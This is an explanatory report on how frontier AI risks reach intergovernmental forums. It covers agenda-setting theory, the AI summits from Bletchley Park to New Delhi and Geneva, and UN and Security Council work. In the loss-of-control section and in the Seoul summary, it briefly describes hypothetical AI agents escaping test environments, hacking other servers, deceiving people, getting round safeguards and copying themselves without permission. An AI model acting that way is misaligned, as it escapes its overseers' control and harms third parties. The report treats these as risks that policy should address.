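# Frontier AI risk at intergovernmental forums: who sets the agenda, what experts contribute, and what national policy results

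## How does a risk from AI get onto an international agenda?

Governments began to meet regularly about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence in 2023. They meet at the United Nations, in existing groups such as the G7, in direct talks between the United States and China, and at a series of AI summits that began that year at Bletchley Park in England. Scientists and policy specialists hold their own meetings alongside these, mostly in private, and write assessments for governments. Some of the concerns that people raise at these meetings end up in declarations, and a few lead to institutions or national laws, but many are discussed only at the meetings.

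### Frontier AI and its risks

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, while other models serve a single function (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). Because the definition has no fixed threshold, a declaration about "frontier AI" covers different models each year even though its wording stays the same. The frontier models of 2023, for example, are not frontier models now.

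Officials often use the risk categories from a report series that the countries at Bletchley Park commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

Malicious use, or *misuse*, is the use of a model to do serious harm. According to a summary of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, criminals in underground marketplaces already sell ransomware written with AI, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

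*Loss of control* means that a model acts outside human direction. The report classifies it as a malfunction, alongside everyday failures such as faulty code and bad medical advice. In February 2026, the report treated the full form, in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control, as hypothetical. In a milder form, an AI agent might leave the sealed environment where its developers are testing it and break into another company's servers. It would be acting outside human direction even if somebody could still switch it off.

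The remaining class, *wider effects on society*, covers harm that builds up when millions of people use the technology as its makers intended. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of creative professions, where early signs suggest that demand for entry-level staff is falling, even though total employment may remain stable. The report found that research is divided on how far such changes will go.

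Different parts of a government handle these classes of risk. An interior ministry already deals with ransomware gangs, and a labour ministry with unemployed young graduates. Before 2023, most governments had no ministry clearly responsible for loss of control over AI, which is one reason the people who wanted action on it sought an international forum.

### Discussed, written down, acted on

When people say a risk is "on the agenda", they may mean that delegates discussed it, that states mentioned it in the text they adopted at the end of the meeting, or that a government or company acted on it afterwards.

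Suppose two university laboratories report that new voice models can imitate an air traffic controller over the radio so well that pilots in a flight simulator obey them. Because planes cross borders, no country can deal with this risk alone, and the laboratories want the next AI summit to take it up.

A risk may fail to reach the agenda before anyone discusses it. The host may have only two days and have promised its voters a meeting about investment. If the risk concerns aviation, the ministries that would worry most may not attend. Another laboratory may also repeat the original experiment and get weaker results, and the officials who draft the programme may then decide to wait.

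Suppose the risk gets past that and ministers discuss it for an hour in closed session. Someone then has to write a sentence that every delegation will accept. One delegation fears that any mention of aviation will frighten travellers, and another refuses language that hints at tests before a model's release. By the last night of drafting, the sentence reads "we recognise risks to critical infrastructure", so people who read only the declaration won't learn that the ministers discussed air traffic control.

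If the sentence survives, the declaration promises that states will test new voice models for this ability. That promise will not be carried out unless a ministry takes on the work, which requires an office with staff, funding, and access to models that companies have not yet released. The risk has reached the level of action if a government testing body adds the test or a regulator requires radios that authenticate the speaker.

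In 2026, a subject discussed at the G7 was left out of the leaders' texts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a May update, made on the margins of a ministers' meeting, to the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which AI developers report on how they manage risk. When the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June, their texts did not mention the process, although they did adopt a declaration on children's safety online that included measures against AI-generated abuse material. The omission does not prove that the Hiroshima process has ended, since developers can keep filing reports without the leaders' endorsement. A risk need not move from discussion to declaration to government action in that order, so counting mentions in declarations is a poor measure of what governments do.

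### Why some problems move and others stall

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the premise that governments face far more problems than they have attention or money for. The best-known account of how they choose among them comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in US federal policy-making, mainly on transport and health, according to Mucciaroni's handbook chapter on the model. He described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often before anyone has asked for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. A problem rises onto the government's agenda when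 the three streams meet, during a short opening that Kingdon called a policy window. A *focusing event*, a sudden and visible incident, can open one. Somebody usually has to bring the streams together, and Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur.

The air traffic example fits this fairly well. The problem is the one found in the simulator study, and the proposal is a pre-release test. Political will is missing, but a near-collision over a large city would probably create it within a week. Without one, the laboratories can only keep their proposal ready. Policy entrepreneurs can do only what their surroundings allow. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) cites a literature review that likens them to surfers "waiting for the big wave".

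But Kingdon studied one government. A forum that adopts its texts by consensus has a separate politics stream for each member, and any member whose politics are unfavourable can keep a sentence out. Members may also disagree about what the problem is. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. International summits have one advantage over the Washington that Kingdon studied, because their dates are known in advance and everyone can prepare for the policy window.

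Critics also have more general complaints about the model. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* warns that its metaphors are so loose that scholars may use the same terms for different things. Mukherjee and Howlett object that streams are not actors and that Kingdon left unclear who the actors are. They also find that attempts to extend the model from agenda-setting to later stages of policy have often fitted the facts badly. Kingdon's model is therefore much more useful for explaining why ministers discuss a risk than why a ministry does or does not act on it two years later.

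Mukherjee and Howlett assign a different type of group to each stream. Advocacy coalitions fight over which option is adopted. Instrument constituencies promote a favourite tool, such as emissions trading, more or less regardless of the problem. *Epistemic communities* work in the problem stream.

Haas (1992) popularised the term "epistemic community" in international relations, in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas argues that their influence starts with uncertainty. When officials cannot tell what a policy will lead to, they do not know what their own country's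 interest is, and they need experts to interpret the raw data. One of his cases is the ozone layer, where governments had to respond to a hypothesised threat to something invisible and high above the ground. Experts who tell one government where its interests lie may tell others the same, and the governments' policies begin to converge. Experts who win posts inside ministries and international secretariats can make that influence last.

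The parallel with frontier AI is clear, particularly for loss of control, a danger that governments have had to judge largely from experts' accounts. But a group of eminent AI researchers qualifies as an epistemic community only if its members agree on what causes the danger and what would count as evidence for it. Although Haas said that members need not be natural scientists, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that later research studied few others.

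Haas also wrote that how far states follow such a network still depends heavily on the distribution of power between them. One study in his collection, on the economists who helped to plan the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, concluded that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Frontier AI may have been such a matter in early 2023, but it is hard to argue that it still is.

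### Officials, experts and the rooms between

Diplomats sort meetings by who attends. *Track 1* talks are between officials, who speak for their governments and can commit them. *Track 2* talks are between outside experts only. *Track 1.5* talks include both, and the officials usually attend in a personal capacity so that they can listen and try out ideas without committing their governments. An *expert dialogue* is a closed Track 1.5 or Track 2 meeting of scientists and policy specialists from several countries, and it often ends in a joint statement. At one such dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists discussed "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross.

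Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues for international meetings of scientists because scientists can admit uncertainty more easily than politicians can, and can keep talking while their governments quarrel. It concedes that politicians can co-opt independent experts, reframe their findings or blame them, and that some scientists have political loyalties of their own.

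An *intergovernmental forum* is a body or recurring meeting in which states are the members and adopt the texts. Inviting guests from outside government can make a forum harder to classify. At the 2026 Évian summit, France hosted a working lunch for the G7 leaders and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. The G7 remains an intergovernmental forum because only the leaders adopted the summit's declarations.

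### What a forum can produce

The table runs roughly from the weakest output to the strongest, judged by how hard it is for a state to walk away.

| Output | What it is | What it obliges a state to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The host's own account of the discussion | Nothing; the other states have not agreed to the wording |
| Declaration | A text that states adopt or sign together | Nothing in law; a state that ignores it risks political embarrassment |
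| Voluntary commitment | A promise by states or companies to do a specific thing | Nothing that a court would enforce, but outsiders can check whether the promise-maker kept its word |
| Scientific report | An assessment of the evidence by experts | Nothing, including acceptance of the findings |
| Standing institution | A body with a mandate and usually staff and a budget | Whatever its founding document asks of members, often money and regular reports |
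| Treaty | A written agreement under international law | To carry out its terms, once the state has ratified it and it has entered into force |

The scientific report is hard to place in this order. It obliges a state to do less than a voluntary commitment does, but it earns its place by lasting, since a government cannot negotiate the findings away afterwards if the authors are independent. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over what their report contained. The UN's scientific panel on AI went further to protect its independence and declined to recommend any policy, because its co-chairs thought that recommendations would politicise the evidence. Somebody else therefore has to turn the findings into a proposal.

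Standing institutions vary considerably in how secure their mandates are. The UN General Assembly gave the scientific panel a three-year term, while the Global Dialogue, as of July 2026, had a mandate for only one more session. A country that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has to do little more than refrain from undermining the treaty's purpose.

Whether an agreement is legally binding is also a poor predictor of what governments do next. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, rests on a non-binding declaration of December 2025. By July 2026 the State Department was offering grants of $1 million to $50 million under it, with a pilot planned for Panama's ports and customs. The initiative advanced because the US government wanted it to and had the money to fund it.

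### The forums

- The AI summits: Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with Geneva due in June 2027.
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: open to all 193 member states, with its next session in New York in May 2027.
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: 40 experts whose annual report informs the Global Dialogue.
- The International Telecommunication Union: the UN agency that runs the yearly AI for Good summit and works on technical standards.
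- The G7: the leaders and ministers of seven large, rich democracies, often with invited guests.
- The OECD: an organisation of mostly wealthy market democracies that writes principles and gathers evidence on AI policy.
- APEC: 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the United States and China, with China as host in 2026.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization: a Chinese proposal of 2025, whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed.
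- Talks between the United States and China: the two countries with roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, by the UN panel's count.

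## How did the AI summits' agenda change from Bletchley Park to New Delhi?

Britain hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. No host has put "safety" in the title since. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The declarations changed more than the titles. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The New Delhi declaration, which 90 countries have endorsed, doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety".

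### What each host wanted

Britain convened the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The agenda widened six months later, when the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, opened the Seoul summit by proposing innovation and inclusiveness alongside safety as the values that should guide AI, as MLex reported in *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024).

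In June 2025 the Swiss departments for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) reviewed the earlier summits for their government, which was deciding whether to host one. In papers later released as *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (UVEK and EDA, 2026), they wrote that France had turned away from risk at the Paris summit and towards the use of AI in the public interest, and had also wanted to present itself as a centre of innovation. They noted that leading participants in Paris tried to outbid one another with investment promises of hundreds of billions. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars. One concerned trustworthy AI, and the others covered such matters as skills, science and energy efficiency.

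| Summit | Host's aim | Text adopted | Who signed | Who did not | Wording on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Next steps for the safe development of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | No country that attended | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusiveness together | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all joined the Bletchley text | Ministers only: "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
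| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | AI in the public interest; France as a technology centre | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and the United Kingdom | None; the nearest phrase is "advancing Trust and Safety" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI widely | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, which had signed in Paris | None; the nearest phrase is "potential security aspects" |

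Besides Britain and the United States, four countries that had been at Bletchley are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. A country's absence does not show that it refused to sign, because some governments may not have sent anyone with the authority to do so.

### Frontier risk in the texts

Six of the ten paragraphs in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mention frontier AI. The signatories distinguished deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the companies that build the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Their own commitments were milder. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, develop national policies that might well differ, and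 support a network of researchers. The declaration does not describe any capability so dangerous that a developer would have to stop.

The more practical discussion of testing was already recorded in a separate document. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the British chair recorded the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023). China had joined the main declaration but is not listed among the governments in this smaller group.

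The Seoul summit produced both a vaguer text and a more precise one. The leaders' declaration mentions frontier AI in only one of its nine paragraphs, chiefly to note the safety pledges companies made at the summit. An annex supported cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished the declaration and its companion texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

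The ministers who met the next day went considerably further, and also further than Bletchley. Seven of the 19 paragraphs in their statement mention frontier AI. The statement uses "severe" instead of "catastrophic", but it describes what a severe risk would look like. A model might give meaningful help to a terrorist group trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Or it might escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without permission. The ministers accepted that governments had a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of such models.

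The Seoul ministers also planned to identify *thresholds*, the points at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. This plan is the closest any of the summits has come to setting a red line.

The Paris statement sets no threshold and does not use the word "frontier". The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has a single three-sentence paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they undertook to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which covers problems such as false or manipulated content. Elsewhere in the statement, they dealt with digital divides, market concentration and the future of work. They also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one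 of these summits, and welcomed an observatory to track it.

By the New Delhi summit, "security" had replaced "safety". One of the seven thematic sections in the declaration posted by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories agreed that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". That phrase could arguably cover a model that escapes its developer's control, but security more often means protecting a system from theft and hacking. The signatories also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and advice that countries can choose to use.

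The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the fairly short New Delhi text. In six places the signatories "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it. At Bletchley, by contrast, the signatories "resolved" to do things, though modest ones.

Nine days before the date of the New Delhi declaration, EU officials circulated a revised draft to member states, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft's security passage matches the adopted text word for word. If India began with stronger language, someone had removed it before the delegates reached New Delhi.

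Some of what was dropped from the declarations moved elsewhere. Companies' duties went into the Seoul pledges, testing went to the safety institutes, and the job of describing the dangers went to the International AI Safety Report. In New Delhi, companies kept the "frontier" label for a set of "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", but the first of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, is to gather evidence on jobs, skills and productivity. That work is worthwhile, but it is very different from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

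### Why two governments refused in Paris, and why they endorsed New Delhi

ThePrint, an Indian news site, called the United States and the United Kingdom the two big names that refused to sign in Paris. Their reasons seem to have differed.

A British government spokesperson said at the time that the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. The complaint has some merit, since the statement gave only three sentences to what Britain had put at the centre of Bletchley. A footnote in the French presidency's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), also limits the text to civilian uses of AI, although the footnote describes this as the practice of earlier summits too.

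The American objection was nearly the opposite. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. UVEK and EDA mainly recalled his promise that the administration would do everything to defend American leadership in AI, which provoked reactions around the world. An administration hostile to global rules for AI could object to several parts of the Paris statement. The statement called for little regulation directly, but it recommitted its signatories to creating a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, and it mentioned gender equality, environmental sustainability and avoiding market concentration.

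A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and the simplest explanation is that India offered it a different kind of text. The declaration does not contain the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", the two adjectives in the Paris title, and it does not mention the United Nations, human rights or gender. It refers instead to respect for "national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". The American government could endorse this without changing any policy, though it may also have wanted to please the Indian government.

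Britain's endorsement is harder to explain by the reasons it gave for not signing in Paris. The New Delhi text has less on governance than the Paris one and hardly more on national security, so a government that found Paris inadequate should have found New Delhi worse. Britain may have lowered its standard, or it may have been more comfortable signing alongside the Americans than without them. The second explanation seems more likely, though it is an inference from which countries signed each text.

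### How many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration?

News reports give at least four totals for New Delhi. They are compatible, because countries kept joining after the summit ended and some of the totals include organisations as well as countries.

On 21 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had joined the New Delhi Declaration, a total of 88, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By 23 February, MLex reported 89 in *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The next day, the ministry said that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since the 21st, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar,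 still gave the total as 91 in the second half of March, in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

Two official lists provide a check on these totals. The list posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 87 countries and two organisations. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it matches the total of 89. The fullest list, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, had 92 entries on 31 May 2026: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Colombia is the one country added after the count of 91. The best single figure is 90 countries and two organisations, as of 31 May 2026.

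Paris had similar confusion on a smaller scale. The Élysée's first list, issued on the last day, mixed governments with bodies such as UNESCO and the software company Hugging Face, and it included Estonia twice. The later list replaces the second Estonia with Cambodia and omits the companies and charities, leaving 58 countries. Climate Action, a news and events organisation, counted 61.

### Too narrow at first, or too broad later?

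Critics have attacked the summits for opposite reasons. Shortly before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations and campaigners, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in an open letter that his summit was a missed opportunity. They argued that it concentrated on speculative dangers while AI was already harming people at work and in their dealings with the state, and that those people had no place at the meeting. After Paris, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called that summit a missed opportunity, saying governments had not treated the risks of advanced AI with enough urgency.

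The claim that Bletchley neglected present harms is the weaker of two arguments that the summit was too narrow. The signatories devoted a paragraph of the declaration to fairness, bias, privacy, human rights and data protection, and called all of these "critically important". A defender of the British approach could add that governments already had other places to discuss these issues. UVEK and EDA list UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the International Telecommunication Union, and credit the summits with raising the subject to the highest political level for the first time. A prime minister with two days to meet the leaders of the countries that build these systems could reasonably spend them on the danger that no other body covers.

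The complaint about excluded countries is stronger. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states at Bletchley. The Swiss officials judged that industrial countries had dominated all three of the first summits, with few representatives from the Global South apart from India's in Paris. The usual answer is that the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were both there. That is a good answer if the purpose is to restrain developers, but a much weaker one if the summits are meant to speak for everyone who would suffer from a failure, since a cyberattack or an engineered disease would spread beyond the countries that built the model.

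Critics say the later summits abandoned safety, and the texts support them. The Seoul ministerial statement described dangerous capabilities, and the Paris and New Delhi declarations contain no comparable description. Defenders of the later summits reply that participation grew from 28 countries to 90, and that a poor country has little reason to attend a meeting about models it cannot afford to build unless the agenda also includes access and skills. They add that Paris helped to move the subject to the United Nations, where the signatories promised to start the dialogue and the scientific panel, both of which now exist. They can also argue that technical work continued at the institutes and through the scientific report regardless of what the declarations contained.

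These replies show that the work continued, but not that the summits still direct it. A minister who wants money for testing dangerous models can cite the text her government signed in Seoul, but she will find little support in the New Delhi declaration. The growth in membership also looks less impressive given the wording that made it possible. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Israel and Iran, presumably because it required almost nothing of them.

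People who are not especially concerned about frontier risk also complain about weak follow-up. ICT4Peace, a Swiss-based foundation, gathered views on the next summit in its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) and found clear frustration with meetings that produce principles which are not then carried out.

### The contest over Geneva

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. There is no formal procedure for choosing a host, only an informal arrangement between the previous, current and next hosts, according to Switzerland's communications and foreign affairs departments (UVEK and EDA). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, had expressed interest in hosting at Bletchley and again in Paris. Switzerland's Federal Council backed the idea in June 2025, and its president secured India's agreement in New Delhi on 19 February 2026.

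The officials originally gave five goals for hosting, including showing off Swiss AI research, encouraging small firms to use AI, and protecting Geneva's position as a diplomatic centre against New York and the Gulf states. The goals also covered human rights and unequal access to computing power, but none singled out the dangers of the most capable models.

The officials recommended a meeting of ministers because heads of government would need costly security. They planned on about 5 million Swiss francs, compared with the roughly 43 million they estimated for Bletchley. Rösti has since given a more flattering reason, that ministers responsible for AI can have "concrete" discussions, as cash.ch reported in *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). The two reasons are compatible, but the officials had observed that Bletchley and Paris, which leaders attended,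 drew far more attention than Seoul.

On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government announced the theme of the Geneva summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), named two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". By then the estimated cost had risen to about 6 million francs. Some of the money was to come from sponsors, but the government said they would have no influence on the agenda.

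The word "safe" is back, but Rösti has been cautious about what should follow. He told an industry forum in September that he wanted a joint declaration, which the United Arab Emirates would develop further as host in 2028. He also wanted as little regulation as possible, with companies setting most of the standards themselves, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). Several heads of large AI companies had just called for slower development, which Rösti took as a good sign that the industry was building in some protection of its own.

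Members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, thought this was not enough. In early October they put forward a motion whose title translates as "Shaping international AI safety with a Swiss claim to leadership". Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* quotes their argument that being a good host would not suffice, and that the summit needed more resources and an explicit goal with results that others could verify. One of them, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party, raised automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

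The motion asks the government to work in Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models. It also asks the government to support an international network that would provide shared safety standards and independent evaluation, and to strengthen Swiss technical infrastructure. In November the Federal Council said, without giving reasons, that it was ready to accept all these requests, as cash.ch reported in *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council votes next, and a motion binds the government only if both chambers pass it.

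Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who helped to write the motion, believes the government has changed its mind. In a column for the technology news site inside-it.ch, he wrote that after some hesitation it had become keener and was speaking more ambitiously in public. He would like Geneva to be the place where countries negotiate rules for the greatest AI risks, as Basel is for large banks. He also proposes that a Swiss cybersecurity testing institute become an independent examiner of AI models.

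It is too early to tell whether he is right. "Minimum standards" and "minimal regulation" sound similar enough that a government could accept the motion without changing its policy. The two approaches differ mainly in who does the checking. Rösti wants the industry to set up a system to certify companies that follow good practice, as Watson reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, whereas the motion calls for evaluation that is independent of the developers. The motion would also bring the summits back to the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by early 2025. Parliament can instruct the Swiss delegation to argue for such standards in Geneva, but other governments would still have to accept them, including the United States, which refused a much softer text in Paris.

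## What has the United Nations done about frontier AI?

The United Nations has created a global forum and a scientific panel on AI, and its Security Council has held four formal meetings on the subject. None of this obliges governments or companies to do anything about the most capable models, partly because the UN's two main political bodies have limited powers.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations, which governments may ignore, but it can also create and fund new bodies. The Security Council has 15 members and can make decisions that every UN member must carry out. A resolution there needs nine votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it.

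The Council used this power in 2004, when resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle do something similar for AI models that help people build such weapons, if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

### What the Assembly adopted

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024, according to 王's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (2026). The resolution, drafted by the United States, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a means to sustainable development. China followed in July with a resolution on international cooperation, which called for wider access to AI in developing countries. According to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), 140 states backed it. Both texts were mainly about development, which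 made them easy to support.

In September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. These included creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. On 26 August 2025 the member states adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, which established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes that the resolution is not binding.

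In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 people proposed for the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, AP (2026) reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because one of the 40 was Russian. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, and 72 members did not vote.

Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. She argued that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and use them to spread their own model of surveillance. She complained that the selection of the panel's members had not been transparent. The secretary-general, António Guterres, said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

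The Assembly deals with weapons separately, through its committee on disarmament. In late 2025 it demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain, France, Russia and the United States, four of the five states with a veto in the Security Council, voted against it. They may have objected more to its call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons than to human control. A milder resolution, which arranged informal talks in Geneva on military AI, passed by 167 votes to 5, again without American or Russian support.

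### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international meeting on AI to bring every UN member together with companies, charities, academics and engineers. Its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, were the UN ambassadors of two small countries.

They divided the agenda into four themes:

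- the opportunities and implications of AI;
- the "AI divide" between countries that have the technology and those that lack it;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- human rights and human oversight of AI systems.

Frontier risk fell mainly under the third theme, though loss of control is also a failure of human oversight. The scientific panel presented its first report to the full meeting, so delegates heard about the most capable models. Guterres called for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to programmers who let a model write their software from loose instructions. His specific proposals, which had less to do with frontier models, included a pledge on child safety, access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030.

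Tanner and colleagues describe the United States' participation as working-level. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for communications networks, spoke for the EU. He wanted a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

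Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, said building human rights into AI governance would take practical implementation as well as new declarations. The Dialogue can do little about implementation. Its mandate covers one more session, in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Guterres, its most prominent advocate, leaves office at the end of 2026.

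Later in July, Tanner and colleagues' policy forum held a private discussion of the summer's meetings. Several participants thought the Geneva meeting had gone fairly well because the panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Some also saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the subject. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would come next. Both views are reasonable, because the Dialogue brought frontier risk to every government's attention but did not call on any of them to act.

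### Four meetings of the Security Council

The Security Council began discussing AI in 2023. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists the Council's first two formal meetings on AI, along with informal meetings on topics such as hate speech and disinformation. South Korea convened a third formal meeting in September 2025, and France convened a fourth a year later.

| Date | Chair | Outside briefers | Main subject | American position |
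|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | James Cleverly, British foreign secretary | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | The risks of AI in general | Warned against using AI to censor or repress people |
| 19 December 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Opportunities and risks for international security | Convened the meeting |
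| 24 September 2025 | Lee Jae Myung, president of South Korea | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Yejin Choi (Stanford) | Responsible use of AI in peace and war | Dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation" |
| 23 September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Safety risks of the most capable models | Said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |

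The early meetings covered many subjects. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI risks, in 2023, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. No particular accident had prompted the meeting. At the 2025 debate, speakers discussed early warning of conflicts and human oversight of military AI, and Somalia's president complained of "digital colonialism", according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made his remark about existential risk at the same debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

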